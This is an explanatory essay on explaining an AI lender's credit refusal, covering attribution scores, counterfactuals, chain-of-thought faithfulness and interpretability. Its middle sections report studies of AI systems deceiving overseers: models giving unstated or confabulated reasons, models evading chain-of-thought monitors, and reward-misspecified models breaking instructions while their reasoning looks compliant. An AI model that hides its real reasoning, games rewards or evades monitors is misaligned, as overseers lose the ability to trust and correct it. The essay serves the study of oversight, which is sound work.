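The scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the real input and on the baseline. They depend on the baseline, just as Shapley values depend on the replacement text. Researchers use related calculations to estimate how much features inside the model contribute to its output. A lender that uses its model through a pay-per-call API cannot do any of these calculations.

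### Why letters are harder than tables

A table is already divided into columns, but someone has to choose how to divide a letter. Deleting a single word can reverse a sentence, as with "not", or change the meaning of the words around it, as with "father" in "looking after my father". *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scoring features separately fails even for very simple functions when one group of features is correlated, and that scoring whole groups can succeed. It is therefore better to test facts than words, for example by treating every mention of the eleven months as one piece.

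Outputs are also sampled randomly, so comparing one run of each version proves very little. When a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, the lender usually has to estimate the probability of refusal from repeated runs. Reliably distinguishing 0.50 from 0.40 takes about 400 runs of each version, although a drop from 0.90 to 0.40 shows up within a few dozen.

Sampling can also prevent Shapley values from adding up to the total effect. Naudot and colleagues prove that this can happen if the model produces a new answer each time the same combination of input parts comes up in the calculation. Reusing the first answer restores the sum, but they acknowledge that this can make the model look less random than it is. Averaging many answers reduces the noise but doesn't make the sum exact.

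The wording and layout of the input can also affect the test results. In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) ran SHAP on four open language models that predicted bankruptcies, loan repayments and expiring licences. They recommend repeating the test with the items in a different order and with different separators and descriptions, because language models are known to be sensitive to how a table is written out. They also suggest replacing names with neutral labels, since a word such as "profit" may influence the model whatever number follows it. If the missed payment matters only when it comes last on the form, the explanation should include that fact.

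Finally, a long answer has no single score. Naudot and colleagues used a program that measures similarity of meaning to compare each new answer with the original. That may be adequate for their example of guessing a disease from symptoms. But "refuse, because her repayments are high" and "approve, although her repayments are high" share most of their content, so a similarity score could miss the only difference that matters to the applicant. The lender should instead choose a specific outcome, such as a refusal or a mention of the employment gap, and count how often it occurs.

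### Attribution to retrieved documents

Many systems fetch documents and give them to the model along with the question. The lender's software already fetches a credit record and might also fetch pages from a lending manual. Each document can then be one piece in a leave-one-out test or a Shapley calculation.

*MaxShapley* (2025) describes a way to calculate Shapley values for AI search engines with less computation. The usual calculation generates a new answer for every subset of the documents and has a language model grade each whole answer, which makes the scores unstable. MaxShapley instead divides the original answer into key points, has a language model grade how well each document supports each point, and calculates the Shapley values from those grades without generating any more answers. In the paper's tests, this balanced computation and accuracy better than leave-one-out or a common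 approximation of SHAP.

A page in the lender's manual can support the model's recommendation without having influenced it. The page may say that repayments above 40% of income are too high, but the model might have written the same thing without it because it had learned the rule in training. To find out whether the page affected the recommendation, the lender has to remove it and run the model again.

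### What the scores cannot reveal

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows that attribution scores can be no better than guessing at predicting what a change to the input would do, although people often use them for this. For example, a large positive score for income does not guarantee that a higher income would have helped.

Their theorem covers every method that meets two conditions. The scores must add up to the difference from the baseline. And if a model simply adds up a separate effect for each feature, a feature's score must depend only on its own effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients meet both conditions. Suppose someone uses only these scores to decide whether a model has some behaviour near a given input, such as approving more often as income rises. For a sufficiently flexible class of models, any such test satisfies:

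$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Sensitivity is the worst-case probability of detecting the behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the worst-case probability of not reporting it when it is absent. A test with a sensitivity of at least 90% will, for some model that lacks the behaviour, report it with at least 90% probability. In the worst case, the test is no better than reporting the behaviour at random 90% of the time.

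The proof works because the scores also depend on how the model behaves near the baseline, far from the applicant. For any score and any behaviour close to her application, Bilodeau and colleagues can construct a model with that score and that behaviour. The same score for income is therefore possible whether more income would help or hurt her application.

This is a worst-case result, so a lender could argue that it does not apply to its own model. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained small neural networks on eight datasets, including one of credit approvals. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some datasets, but not reliably. None of the networks was a language model, so the experiments do not give an error rate for the loan case.

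The invented example shows the gap. When lines are tested by deleting them, the missed payment has a Shapley value of 0.35, but removing it lowers the probability of refusal by 0.50. The Shapley value is a correct average over several situations, but the applicant wants to know about only one of them.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) calls an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other inputs. SHAP explanations rule out nothing for decision trees of unlimited depth, but they become informative once the depth is limited. The proofs are for tabular data. A large language model is surely closer to the unlimited case, and nobody can give its user a useful limit on its complexity.

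Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model directly, which can take many runs. In one of their examples, testing whether small changes to ten features affect the output takes about 20,000 runs, and the test still has up to a 10% chance of missing an effect. A lender that wants to know the effect of one missed payment needs far fewer runs.

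### Rating the methods against the AI Act

Companies that still want a ranking of methods to choose from can find one in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026). The paper selects ten explanation methods that were each cited in at least ten of 30 surveys. It then scores each method from 1 to 5 on properties such as whether its explanations include only factors that mattered, include all of those factors, stay stable and are brief.

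The legal expert among them worked out which of these properties each article of the AI Act requires. A formula combines the marks into a score between 0 and 1, giving less weight to properties that an article only partly requires. It also excludes methods of the wrong kind, such as those that describe only a model's overall behaviour when the article concerns a decision about one person.

For Article 86, the right to an explanation of an individual decision, SHAP scored 0.80, Anchors 0.68 and RuleSHAP 0.67. Anchors searches for a short rule, such as "repayments above 38% of pay", under which the model nearly always gives the same result. RuleSHAP uses SHAP scores to build a set of if-then rules. SHAP also scored highest for Articles 13 and 14 (0.84) and Article 11 (0.76).

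These scores are expert judgements. ChatGPT drafted the marks, and the researchers revised every one after consulting the literature. They warn that the marks are meaningful only for comparing these ten methods and that a high score does not prove legal compliance. The ranking stayed the same when they changed the legal weights by up to 0.2, but they did not vary the marks in this check.

The marks affect the ranking more. SHAP ranks first for Article 86 partly because it received 5 out of 5 both for including only factors that mattered and for missing none. If both marks were 3, the formula would give it 0.67, just behind Anchors. There are good reasons to lower them. Bilodeau and colleagues show that a feature with a SHAP score of zero can still affect the model's output, so full marks for missing nothing are hard to justify. Sovrano and colleagues also gave those marks to exact SHAP values,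 which are impractical to compute for an application with dozens of facts. The ranking is a reasonable guide to which methods to try, but a method's place in it is a poor reason to accept an explanation that the method produced.

### Counterfactual explanations

Attribution scores also have a practical drawback. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a study of credit risk, points out that neither loan officers nor applicants read lists of positive and negative numbers. Some lenders may have a language model turn the numbers into prose, but fluent prose is persuasive even when the numbers don't support it. A counterfactual explanation of the kind the EU's Court of Justice mentioned, such as "the loan would have been approved if repayments had been 500 euros instead of 780", needs hardly any rewording.

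In the strict definition that Günther and colleagues use, a counterfactual is the smallest change $v$ that reverses the decision $c$:

$$\min_v \lVert v \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad c(x+v) \neq c(x)$$

There is no obvious way to measure the size of a change to a letter, and search programs often return a small change rather than the smallest one. Günther and colleagues prove that if the model can be arbitrarily complex, such a counterfactual shows nothing certain about other inputs. Approval at 500 euros does not guarantee approval at 450, so the lender should test the amounts in between and on either side before giving the applicant a target.

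The lender also has to change every figure that depends on the repayments. At 500 euros, the applicant's current repayments are 19% of her pay instead of 30%, and the new loan would bring the share to 30% instead of 41%. If the form still says 41%, the test shows how the model handles a contradiction. Since the model's answers vary, the lender should report how often the model recommended approval and keep the exact text of both versions.

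### Using a counterfactual to contest a decision

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites an argument by the legal scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale that an attribution can be accurate and still explain nothing useful if it does not help the person affected by a decision challenge it or get it corrected. For example, an explanation that tells a refused applicant how to get a loan next year may not help them show that this year's refusal was wrong.

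Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that common explanation methods cannot show that a particular decision was wrong. Suppose a model rejects a loan applicant, and a counterfactual shows that it would have approved an almost identical one. If similar people should get the same decision, the model made a mistake about one of them, but the mistake may have been the approval. LIME might suggest that asking for a larger loan improves the chances of approval. Even if this is as absurd as it seems, it proves only that the model's estimates are wrong somewhere near this applicant, and Anchors has the same weakness.

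Freiesleben and colleagues name three kinds of evidence that should lead a lender to reverse a decision by its own standards:

- other models, built in the same way and equally accurate, disagree about the applicant;
- the lender had wrong information about her, and the correct information would change the result;
- she has relevant evidence that the system never considered.

The paper is right that a counterfactual alone does not show that a refusal was a mistake. But the second kind of evidence depends on a counterfactual, because someone has to correct the information in the application and run the model again. The paper calls this what-if access and treats it as something beyond ordinary explanation methods, though in practice it is a counterfactual that the applicant chooses and the lender tests. A lender that trusts its model enough to refuse people with it can hardly reject the same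 model's recommendation when the information is correct.

A tested counterfactual can also support an objection unrelated to errors in the data. If the model refuses the woman's letter in informal English but approves the same facts in formal English, the reason in the file was incomplete, and the lender would have to defend refusing people for how they write. The test does not prove that she would repay the loan.

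The woman's case is strongest if the missed payment belongs to another customer with the same name. Suppose she proves this, and the lender corrects the record and runs the application a hundred times. If refusals fall from about 90 to about 40, she has good grounds to demand a new decision, even though nobody knows how the model weighed the payment.

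## Asking the model for its reasons

The lender could also simply ask the model why it recommended refusal. This takes one more run and produces prose that anyone can read.

The lender can get such a reason in three ways. It can ask for one after the recommendation, which is how the sentence about high repayments got into the woman's file. It can read the chain of thought the model wrote before its recommendation. Or it can ask the model to report on its own internal state, for example how confident it was, or whether it was still processing the letter when it compared the repayments with her income.

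### Why each kind of reason could be true or false

A model that explains its decision afterwards is still predicting text, now from a context that includes the application, its own reasoning and the word "refuse". Attention gives it access to activations at earlier positions, so information about what drove the refusal may still be available. But the model doesn't have to use that information, and it can produce a plausible reason from the application alone.

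A model can explain a decision it never made. Veldanda (2026), in *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, gave five models invented cases from hiring, medicine, credit and law. Each prompt stated the decision and asked the model only to justify it. Veldanda then asked the same model to justify the opposite decision in the same case. Apart from four technical errors, the models supplied both justifications every time.

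A chain of thought is more likely to be true, because each token the model writes becomes input for the next. If the model writes that repayments would take 41% of the applicant's pay and then refuses because of that figure, the text was part of the cause. However, the model can draw on the whole application at every step, so the informal English in the letter can influence the recommendation without appearing in the reasoning. The refusal may also have been determined while the model was processing the form, before it wrote reasoning that leads to that result.

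A model's report on an internal state is true if the computation that produces the report depends on that state in the right way. A model can also produce such a report without this dependence, by imitating human writing about confidence and deliberation.

### Experiments with planted hints

Researchers can test a model's stated reasons by introducing a known influence on its answer and checking whether the model mentions it. Turpin, Michael and colleagues did this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They asked GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 to reason step by step through multiple-choice questions, using prompts biased towards a particular answer. In some prompts, the correct answer to every worked example was "(A)". In others, the user suggested an answer.

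The bias lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported a biased answer, and only one mentioned the bias. On questions about social stereotypes, the models often justified a stereotyped answer with some other detail of the story.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. They asked each question with and without a hint to one answer. The hints included a user's opinion, an answer hidden in the prompt's metadata, and a message giving the model an answer obtained through unauthorised access. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the chain of thought acknowledged using the hint. They corrected the acknowledgement rate for answers that would have changed by chance.

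Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Claude's chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that acknowledged it, at roughly 2,000 tokens against 1,400, so the omissions were not simply due to short chains.

These rates make silence about a factor weak evidence that the factor didn't matter. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that informal English influenced the woman's refusal. Assume that the model would mention it 25% of the time if it had, and never if it hadn't. If the chain of thought doesn't mention it, the probability becomes:

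$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.75}{0.5 \times 0.75 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 0.43$$

The auditor has read the whole chain of thought and learned very little about the letter. The real rate for loan applications could be quite different, because they are not multiple-choice questions with planted hints, but the auditor would need to measure it before treating an omission from the chain of thought as reassuring.

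Both models date from early 2025. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, reviewed the system cards that developers publish with newer models. Anthropic's cards still record unfaithful reasoning, though less of it in more powerful models. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra suggests that the model's reasoning is, in some scenarios, less faithful than that of a previous-generation model.

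The loan officer cannot tell from a rate whether the reasoning in this particular file is faithful. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) presents a method intended to judge individual chains of thought. The method traces part of the model's internal computation for each sentence and uses these traces to build a diagram of how the sentences depend on each other. It then builds a second diagram from the model's representations of the written text and measures how far the two differ. It outperformed earlier detectors on four datasets, but the labels in those datasets rest on observable signs of unfaithfulness, because nobody has a complete record of the true reasoning. The method also requires access to the model's weights.

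### A sum the model explained wrongly

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* examines an addition problem, in which the model had nothing to hide. When models leave out hints, by contrast, they may do so because using them looks like cheating. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59 and followed the calculation using attribution graphs, which are diagrams of which features influenced which others.

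The model worked along two paths at once. One path approximated the sum, and the other worked out the last digit, which had to be 5 because 6 + 9 is 15. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1, and adding the tens.

The explanation doesn't describe how the model reached 95, although the arithmetic is correct and a pupil could use it to get the same answer. Anthropic's researchers suggest that the model learned to explain sums from people's written explanations, but had to learn to calculate them by whatever internal method worked. A model could easily explain a credit refusal in the same way, because there is plenty of published text about why lenders refuse people, and "repayments too high for income" is one of the most common reasons in it.

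### Tests of introspection

In the arithmetic case, the researchers had to work out what the model was doing before they could judge its explanation. Lindsey, also at Anthropic, avoided this problem in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) by putting a known state into the model. Lindsey recorded the activation pattern for a concept, such as text in capital letters, and added it to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation. This is an intervention, a deliberate change to activations that tests what they cause. The model then had to say whether it noticed an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about.

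Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models tested, detected and named the injected concept in about 20% of trials at the most favourable layer and strength. It never reported an injection in 100 control trials without one. It usually missed weaker injections, and stronger ones tended to make it incoherent.

In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's own answer and asked the model whether it had meant to write that word. The model usually called it an accident. But when Lindsey also injected the activations for "bread" at an earlier point in the conversation, the model more often accepted the word as its own, and sometimes invented a reason for it. Its judgement therefore depended partly on its earlier activations, not just on the text. This is evidence of introspection, but it also shows that a model can have some access to an internal state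 and still confabulate about it.

A test closer to lending gave better results. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and a smaller version of it to choose between options such as loans or flats, according to randomly generated weights for each option's attributes. The models could report these weights with useful accuracy, although the training examples never stated them. Further training in reporting the weights made the reports more accurate, including for decisions that this training did not cover.

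The lender can't assume that its own model does this equally well. The researchers knew the correct weights because they had created them, but nobody knows how much an eleven-month employment gap counts in an ordinary model. If the model's answer is that the gap "mattered a little", the lender should treat this as a hypothesis and test it by changing the gap.

### What an observer can predict from the reasoning

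A chain of thought can be useful even if it isn't a complete account of the decision. Monitorability is how well an observer can predict or detect a model's behaviour from its chain of thought. The observer is usually another language model, which developers call a monitor.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, recommends monitoring chains of thought alongside other safety methods, but describes the approach as imperfect and possibly fragile. In tests reported in *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan and colleagues, 2026), monitors that read the reasoning did better than those given only the model's actions, and longer chains of thought were usually easier to monitor.

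Davies and Bearman, who study AI policy, set out five conditions that must all hold for this kind of monitoring to work. They propose one thing for developers to disclose about each condition.

| Condition | How it can fail | Proposed disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes out its reasoning and needs to do so for complex tasks | Reasoning moves into the model's activations | Access to the full reasoning for qualified outsiders, and details of the model's architecture |
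| People can read the reasoning | The wording drifts away from ordinary language | An average legibility score from 0 to 4 |
| The reasoning is faithful | The text leaves out or disguises what produced the answer | Scores on several tests of faithfulness |
| The monitor catches harmful behaviour | The monitor is too weak, or the reasoning misleads it | The share of harmful behaviour that it misses |
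| The reasoning adds something to the actions | The reasoning is too poor to help, or the actions are enough | Detection rates with and without the reasoning |

Researchers need several tests for faithfulness because a chain of thought can be unfaithful in different ways. If the model has already settled on its answer and is only justifying it, a planted hint may expose this. Sometimes the model needs the extra computation from writing more tokens, but the words don't describe that computation. Researchers look for this by changing or removing parts of the text and checking whether performance drops as expected. A model could also encode information in its exact choice of words, in which case rewording the text without changing its apparent meaning would make the answers worse.

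Davies and Bearman checked what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October 2026. None had covered all five conditions, but at least one developer had reported on each condition. The companies use different tests and mostly run them privately, so a lender can't compare their figures to pick the model with the most reliable reasoning.

The lender can run a small version of the last two checks itself if it has the chains of thought. It would take a few hundred old applications, rewrite each letter in formal English, and run both versions repeatedly to find where the wording changes the recommendation. It would then ask a monitor to pick out those cases, once with the original version's chain of thought and once without it. If the monitor does no better with the reasoning, the lender has no grounds for using that reasoning as evidence of whether writing style affected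 a recommendation, however sensible it looks.

### When the model has to write its reasoning down

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gave a good reply to the hint experiments in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). A model can follow a hint such as "a professor thinks the answer is C" without any working, so it has no need to write about the hint. METR repeated the experiments with hints that took real work to use. The models almost always did that work in the chain of thought, where an observer could find it, even when they gave misleading reasons for doing it.

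The same should apply to a difficult credit file. If the model cannot reconcile three bank statements and calculate an income from irregular payments without writing out the steps, the intermediate figures will appear in its reasoning. An auditor can check those figures and find a mistake even if the model later gives a false reason for refusing credit.

But the lender most needs to know about influences that require no working. A model can respond to informal English, a foreign name or a mention of religion without calculating anything, and comparing 41% with a 40% limit takes almost no calculation. The reply is convincing for long calculations, but much less so for the kinds of bias that a refused applicant might want to challenge.

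*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) makes a related distinction between influence (why a model gave an answer) and process (the steps it took to reach it). A model may have to write out its calculation of the applicant's income and still omit what made it interpret every doubtful payment against her. Its written reasoning would be good evidence about the process but poor evidence about the influence.

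### Models that need less written reasoning

The reply also depends on how much models can do without writing out their reasoning, which is increasing. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government research body that tests advanced models before their release. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a report for the institute, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated.

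凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, gives figures for mathematics problems that models solved without writing out any working. GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for previously tested models. A model that can do this can probably also assess an ordinary loan application without writing anything down, although lending is a different task from mathematics.

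OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) investigates the causes. It uses two indirect measures: how well a model performs without a chain of thought, and how well it can control what its chain of thought contains. Performance without written reasoning improves as the base model's perplexity falls. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text of $N$ tokens:

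$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\right)$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. A perplexity of 8 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Developers try to lower perplexity in pretraining because doing so generally improves the model. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence of the same relationship and wants all leading developers to publish their figures. If the relationship holds, ordinary progress will reduce models' need for written reasoning, even if no developer intends it.

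Some changes to a model's architecture have the same effect. Davies and Bearman cite media reports that GPT-6 Astra is a "looped transformer", a design that passes activations through the same layers several times before producing a token, which allows more computation per token. OpenAI has not categorically confirmed that the model uses this design.

OpenAI also found that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over its chain of thought. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor and can sometimes evade monitors when testers push it to. Both measures in the study are imperfect, since a model that can reason without writing may still write out its reasoning in normal use. Even so, OpenAI expects chains of thought to become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent.

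### Training on the wrong reward

Reasoning can also become uninformative if the grader in reinforcement learning rewards something the developer didn't intend. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026) tested how this affects the chain of thought.

They trained pairs of models that differed only in their reward, which matched the instructions for one model and conflicted with them for the other. In the task most similar to a loan assessment, the model compared two answers that people had rated as equally good, one written by Google's Gemini and one by Anthropic's Claude. The correct reward favoured equal scores, while the faulty reward favoured 0.9 for Gemini and 0.1 for Claude. In two other tasks, the faulty reward favoured answers that exceeded a word limit and programs that passed only some of their tests.

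With the faulty rewards, the models produced the unwanted behaviour 87% of the time on average, compared with 5% for the control models. Their chains of thought mostly still discussed the instructions. In the word-limit task, a model could reason about staying within the limit and then write three times that many words. A monitor that read the reasoning flagged only 18% of the outputs that broke the instructions.

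Yan and Hewitt also asked whether the monitor could identify which reward a model had received. They scored it by multiplying the share of wrongly trained cases it flagged by the share of control cases it left alone. A perfect monitor would score 1, and tossing a coin would score 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The monitor averaged 0.17, and scored between 0.01 and 0.04 on the task with Gemini and Claude, because it hardly ever flagged a case.

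These results are more worrying for a lender than the hint experiments, because a monitor can check the reasoning for a hint planted in the prompt, but a preference learned in training does not appear in the loan application. If a developer's grader had given slightly higher scores to formal prose, the model might mark down informal letters while its reasoning mentioned only repayments and income. The experiments used strong, deliberate faults and three open models, so the 18% is not an estimate of the rate in commercial systems.

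Yan and Hewitt also found a partial remedy. They had a language model infer from training examples what the reward really favoured, and added that description to the prompts during training. The models then wrote more openly about the faulty reward, and monitorability rose by 24 or 42 percentage points on average, depending on the measure.

Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe another approach, which rewards chains of thought that are informative about the model's own output. Their measure is mutual information, the amount by which knowing the reasoning $C$ reduces uncertainty about the output $O$:

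$$I(C;O) = H(O) - H(O \mid C)$$

$H$ stands for uncertainty. The researchers first made the reasoning of three test models less informative, and training then improved monitorability in all three. But reasoning can predict an output without explaining it. A chain of thought that ends with "so I should refuse" predicts the refusal perfectly and may still omit the letter. A lender would want to know whether such training also makes models mention the causes of their decisions more often.

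### When the lender sees only a summary

Many lenders can't read the full chain of thought. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) reviewed the documentation of four AI vendors and found that some return only a summary of the reasoning or leave it out. Davies and Bearman mention two reasons: competitors could train their own models on the full text, and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer doesn't.

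A summary adds another step at which information can be lost. If it doesn't mention the employment gap, the lender can't tell whether the model didn't consider the gap, considered it without writing about it, or wrote about it in a passage that the summary left out. If the summary does mention the gap, the lender has a useful lead but still has to find out whether the gap affected the recommendation.

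A lender that sees only summaries also can't delete or reword a step in the original reasoning to check whether the answer depended on it. The lender can ask the model to write an assessment in its visible answer, but if the model has already reasoned out of sight, this assessment is another explanation after the fact.

Even without seeing the hidden reasoning, the lender can keep the exact input, summary and recommendation for each case, and test the stated reasons by changing the application. Suppose the summary gives high repayments as the only reason for refusal. If lowering the repayments makes no difference but rewriting the letter reverses most refusals, the summary was misleading.

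To get more than this, the lender has to negotiate access with the developer or run a model with published weights on its own computers. It would then have every token the model writes, though the full text could still be unfaithful. Davies and Bearman propose giving full access to qualified outsiders, such as accredited researchers and independent evaluators. METR has already received full chains of thought from developers under agreed terms. Such access would help a supervisor more than it would help the lender, because an outside evaluator would probably study the model's general behaviour rather than one woman's application.

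### Explanations that differ between groups

An applicant may also get a worse explanation than someone else with the same facts and decision. Veldanda tested this with 80 pairs of cases, 20 of them about credit. The two cases in a pair differed only in what they indicated about the person's gender, race, age or religion, often only through a name. Across the five models, the two explanations differed on average by about 30 words in length and about two school grades in reading difficulty. The medians were 13.5 words and 1.3 grades. The differences in length were 5.9 times as large for Qwen3 32B as for Llama 3.3 70B.

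Veldanda found statistically significant differences on all eight measures, but this is weaker evidence of unequal treatment than it seems. Veldanda tested whether the size of the difference between the two explanations, regardless of which group did better, was typically above zero. Almost any two texts that aren't identical will differ by more than zero, so two names from the same group might well have produced a significant result too. Veldanda also found that the direction of the differences varied between groups, with no single pattern of disadvantage.

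A lender that repeats the test should therefore include pairs of names from the same group and check how much larger the differences are between groups than within them. It should also record which applicants get the shorter or harder explanations.

Veldanda tried two instructions on the two models with the largest differences. One was to ignore personal characteristics, and the other was to give everyone equally detailed and respectful explanations. Neither significantly reduced the differences in style. A fixed form would probably work better, with the same headings and figures for every applicant and as little wording from the model as possible.

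## Tracing the computation inside the model

Someone with the model's weights can examine its computation directly, instead of inferring it from changed applications or relying on the model's own explanation. They first look for units inside the model that people can understand, then for the connections between those units.

### Reading one property with a probe

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read one property from activations. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the lender's model registers the informal English in the woman's letter. She collects a thousand other letters, labels each one formal or informal, runs them through the model, and records the activation $x$ at the end of each letter in one of the middle layers. She then fits a list of weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

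$$p(\text{informal}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+b)}}$$

comes out near 1 for informal letters and near 0 for formal ones. If the probe also sorts new letters correctly, the activations contain information about formality.

A trained probe needs so little computation that a developer could run it on every application. But the researcher has to know in advance what to look for, and the probe may instead detect something correlated with it. If the informal letters in her sample are also shorter, the probe may be detecting length. A successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information. A model that handles English well can almost certainly distinguish formal from informal writing, whether or not the difference affects its recommendations.

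### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

To find concepts that nobody thought to label, researchers have to break activations into parts, and the obvious parts are neurons. Besides attention, each layer has a block called a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which contains thousands of neurons. A neuron calculates a single number from the activation it receives, multiplies a fixed list of numbers by it, and adds the result to the activation passed to later layers. Researchers say a neuron fires when its number is large.

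Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they fire on inputs that seem to have nothing in common. Anthropic (2023) cites one in an image model that responded to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many concepts. This is possible because a space with 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 directions at exact right angles to each other, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. Concepts stored along those directions interfere with each other only a little.

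### Learning features with a sparse autoencoder

If superposition is the problem, researchers should look for directions instead of neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. A feature is a pattern in the activations that corresponds to a concept people can name. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, give the formula for the strengths $f$ of the features in an activation $x$. A second formula rebuilds the activation from them:

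$$f = g\bigl(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{pre}})+b_{\text{enc}}\bigr), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}f+b_{\text{pre}}$$

The function $g$ usually sets negative values to zero. In the simplest version, training adjusts the matrices $W$ and the constants $b$ to minimise

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalises an inaccurate copy of the activation, and the second penalises using many features. A higher $\lambda$ breaks each activation into fewer features, which makes it easier to read but makes the copy less accurate.

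Researchers do not specify which concepts the autoencoder should find. They name each feature afterwards by reading the passages in which it is strongest, and they can get the name wrong. In *Circuit Tracing*, which used features from a related kind of network, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) took one feature to mean that a sum ends in 5, but it represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Features can also be narrower than the concept a researcher has in mind. The same researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all twelve. A researcher who switches off one "informal writing" feature and sees no change in the recommendation may have missed other features that also represent informal writing.

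In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that simple probes beat sparse autoencoders at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. Arora and colleagues also note that methods trained on labelled examples often outperform sparse autoencoders. This makes sense because an autoencoder has to represent everything in an activation, while a probe only has to detect one property. A lender that already suspects writing style influences its model would do better with a probe. Sparse autoencoders are more useful for finding influences that nobody suspected.

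### Changing activations to test a cause

To find what caused an output, which neither probes nor features show, researchers intervene on the activations. They can remove a unit's contribution by setting its activation to zero or to its average over many inputs. The average is often better because zeros can produce activations unlike any in normal use. Researchers can also swap in the activation from another input, such as the same letter in formal English, or add a pattern, as Lindsey did in the introspection experiments.

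The researcher with the formality probe could remove the probe's direction $w$ from the woman's activations and run her application a hundred times. If refusals fell from about 90 to about 40, something along that direction contributed to the recommendation. That something might not be formality, because the direction could also carry information about the applicant's education or first language. Removing a few random directions of the same size would show whether any disturbance has this effect.

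### From Dallas to Austin

An intervention tests a cause that the researcher already suspects. An attribution graph, the kind of diagram Anthropic used for the sum 36 + 59, can suggest causes to test. The introductory example in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) is an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Austin". The model might first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised the answer from a similar sentence.

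Ameisen and colleagues begin by replacing the MLPs with a more readable copy called a cross-layer transcoder. It is related to the sparse autoencoder, but it imitates what the MLPs do to an activation. Each of its features takes the activation at one layer as input and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Training again favours an accurate copy with few active features. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active at each token.

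This copy is not very accurate on its own. For a smaller model with 18 layers, the best copy chose the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of the test prompts, a set that excluded the easiest predictions. The researchers therefore add an error term wherever the copy and the original differ on the prompt they are studying. This makes the outputs match exactly, but nobody can interpret the error terms.

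Next they freeze attention. They take the attention weights from the original model's run on this prompt and treat them as fixed numbers, and they do the same with a rescaling step in each layer. After this, the input to each feature is a plain sum of contributions from earlier parts of the graph. The contribution of a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

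Here $a_s$ measures how strongly the source is active on this prompt, and $w_{s\to t}$ adds up the weights along every direct route from it to the target. If a Dallas feature had an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a Texas feature, it would contribute 2.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of these connections, so the researchers prune the graph. They score each feature by its total direct and indirect influence on the output and discard the weakest. The default settings remove about 90% of the features, and the graph then explains about 20% less of the behaviour.

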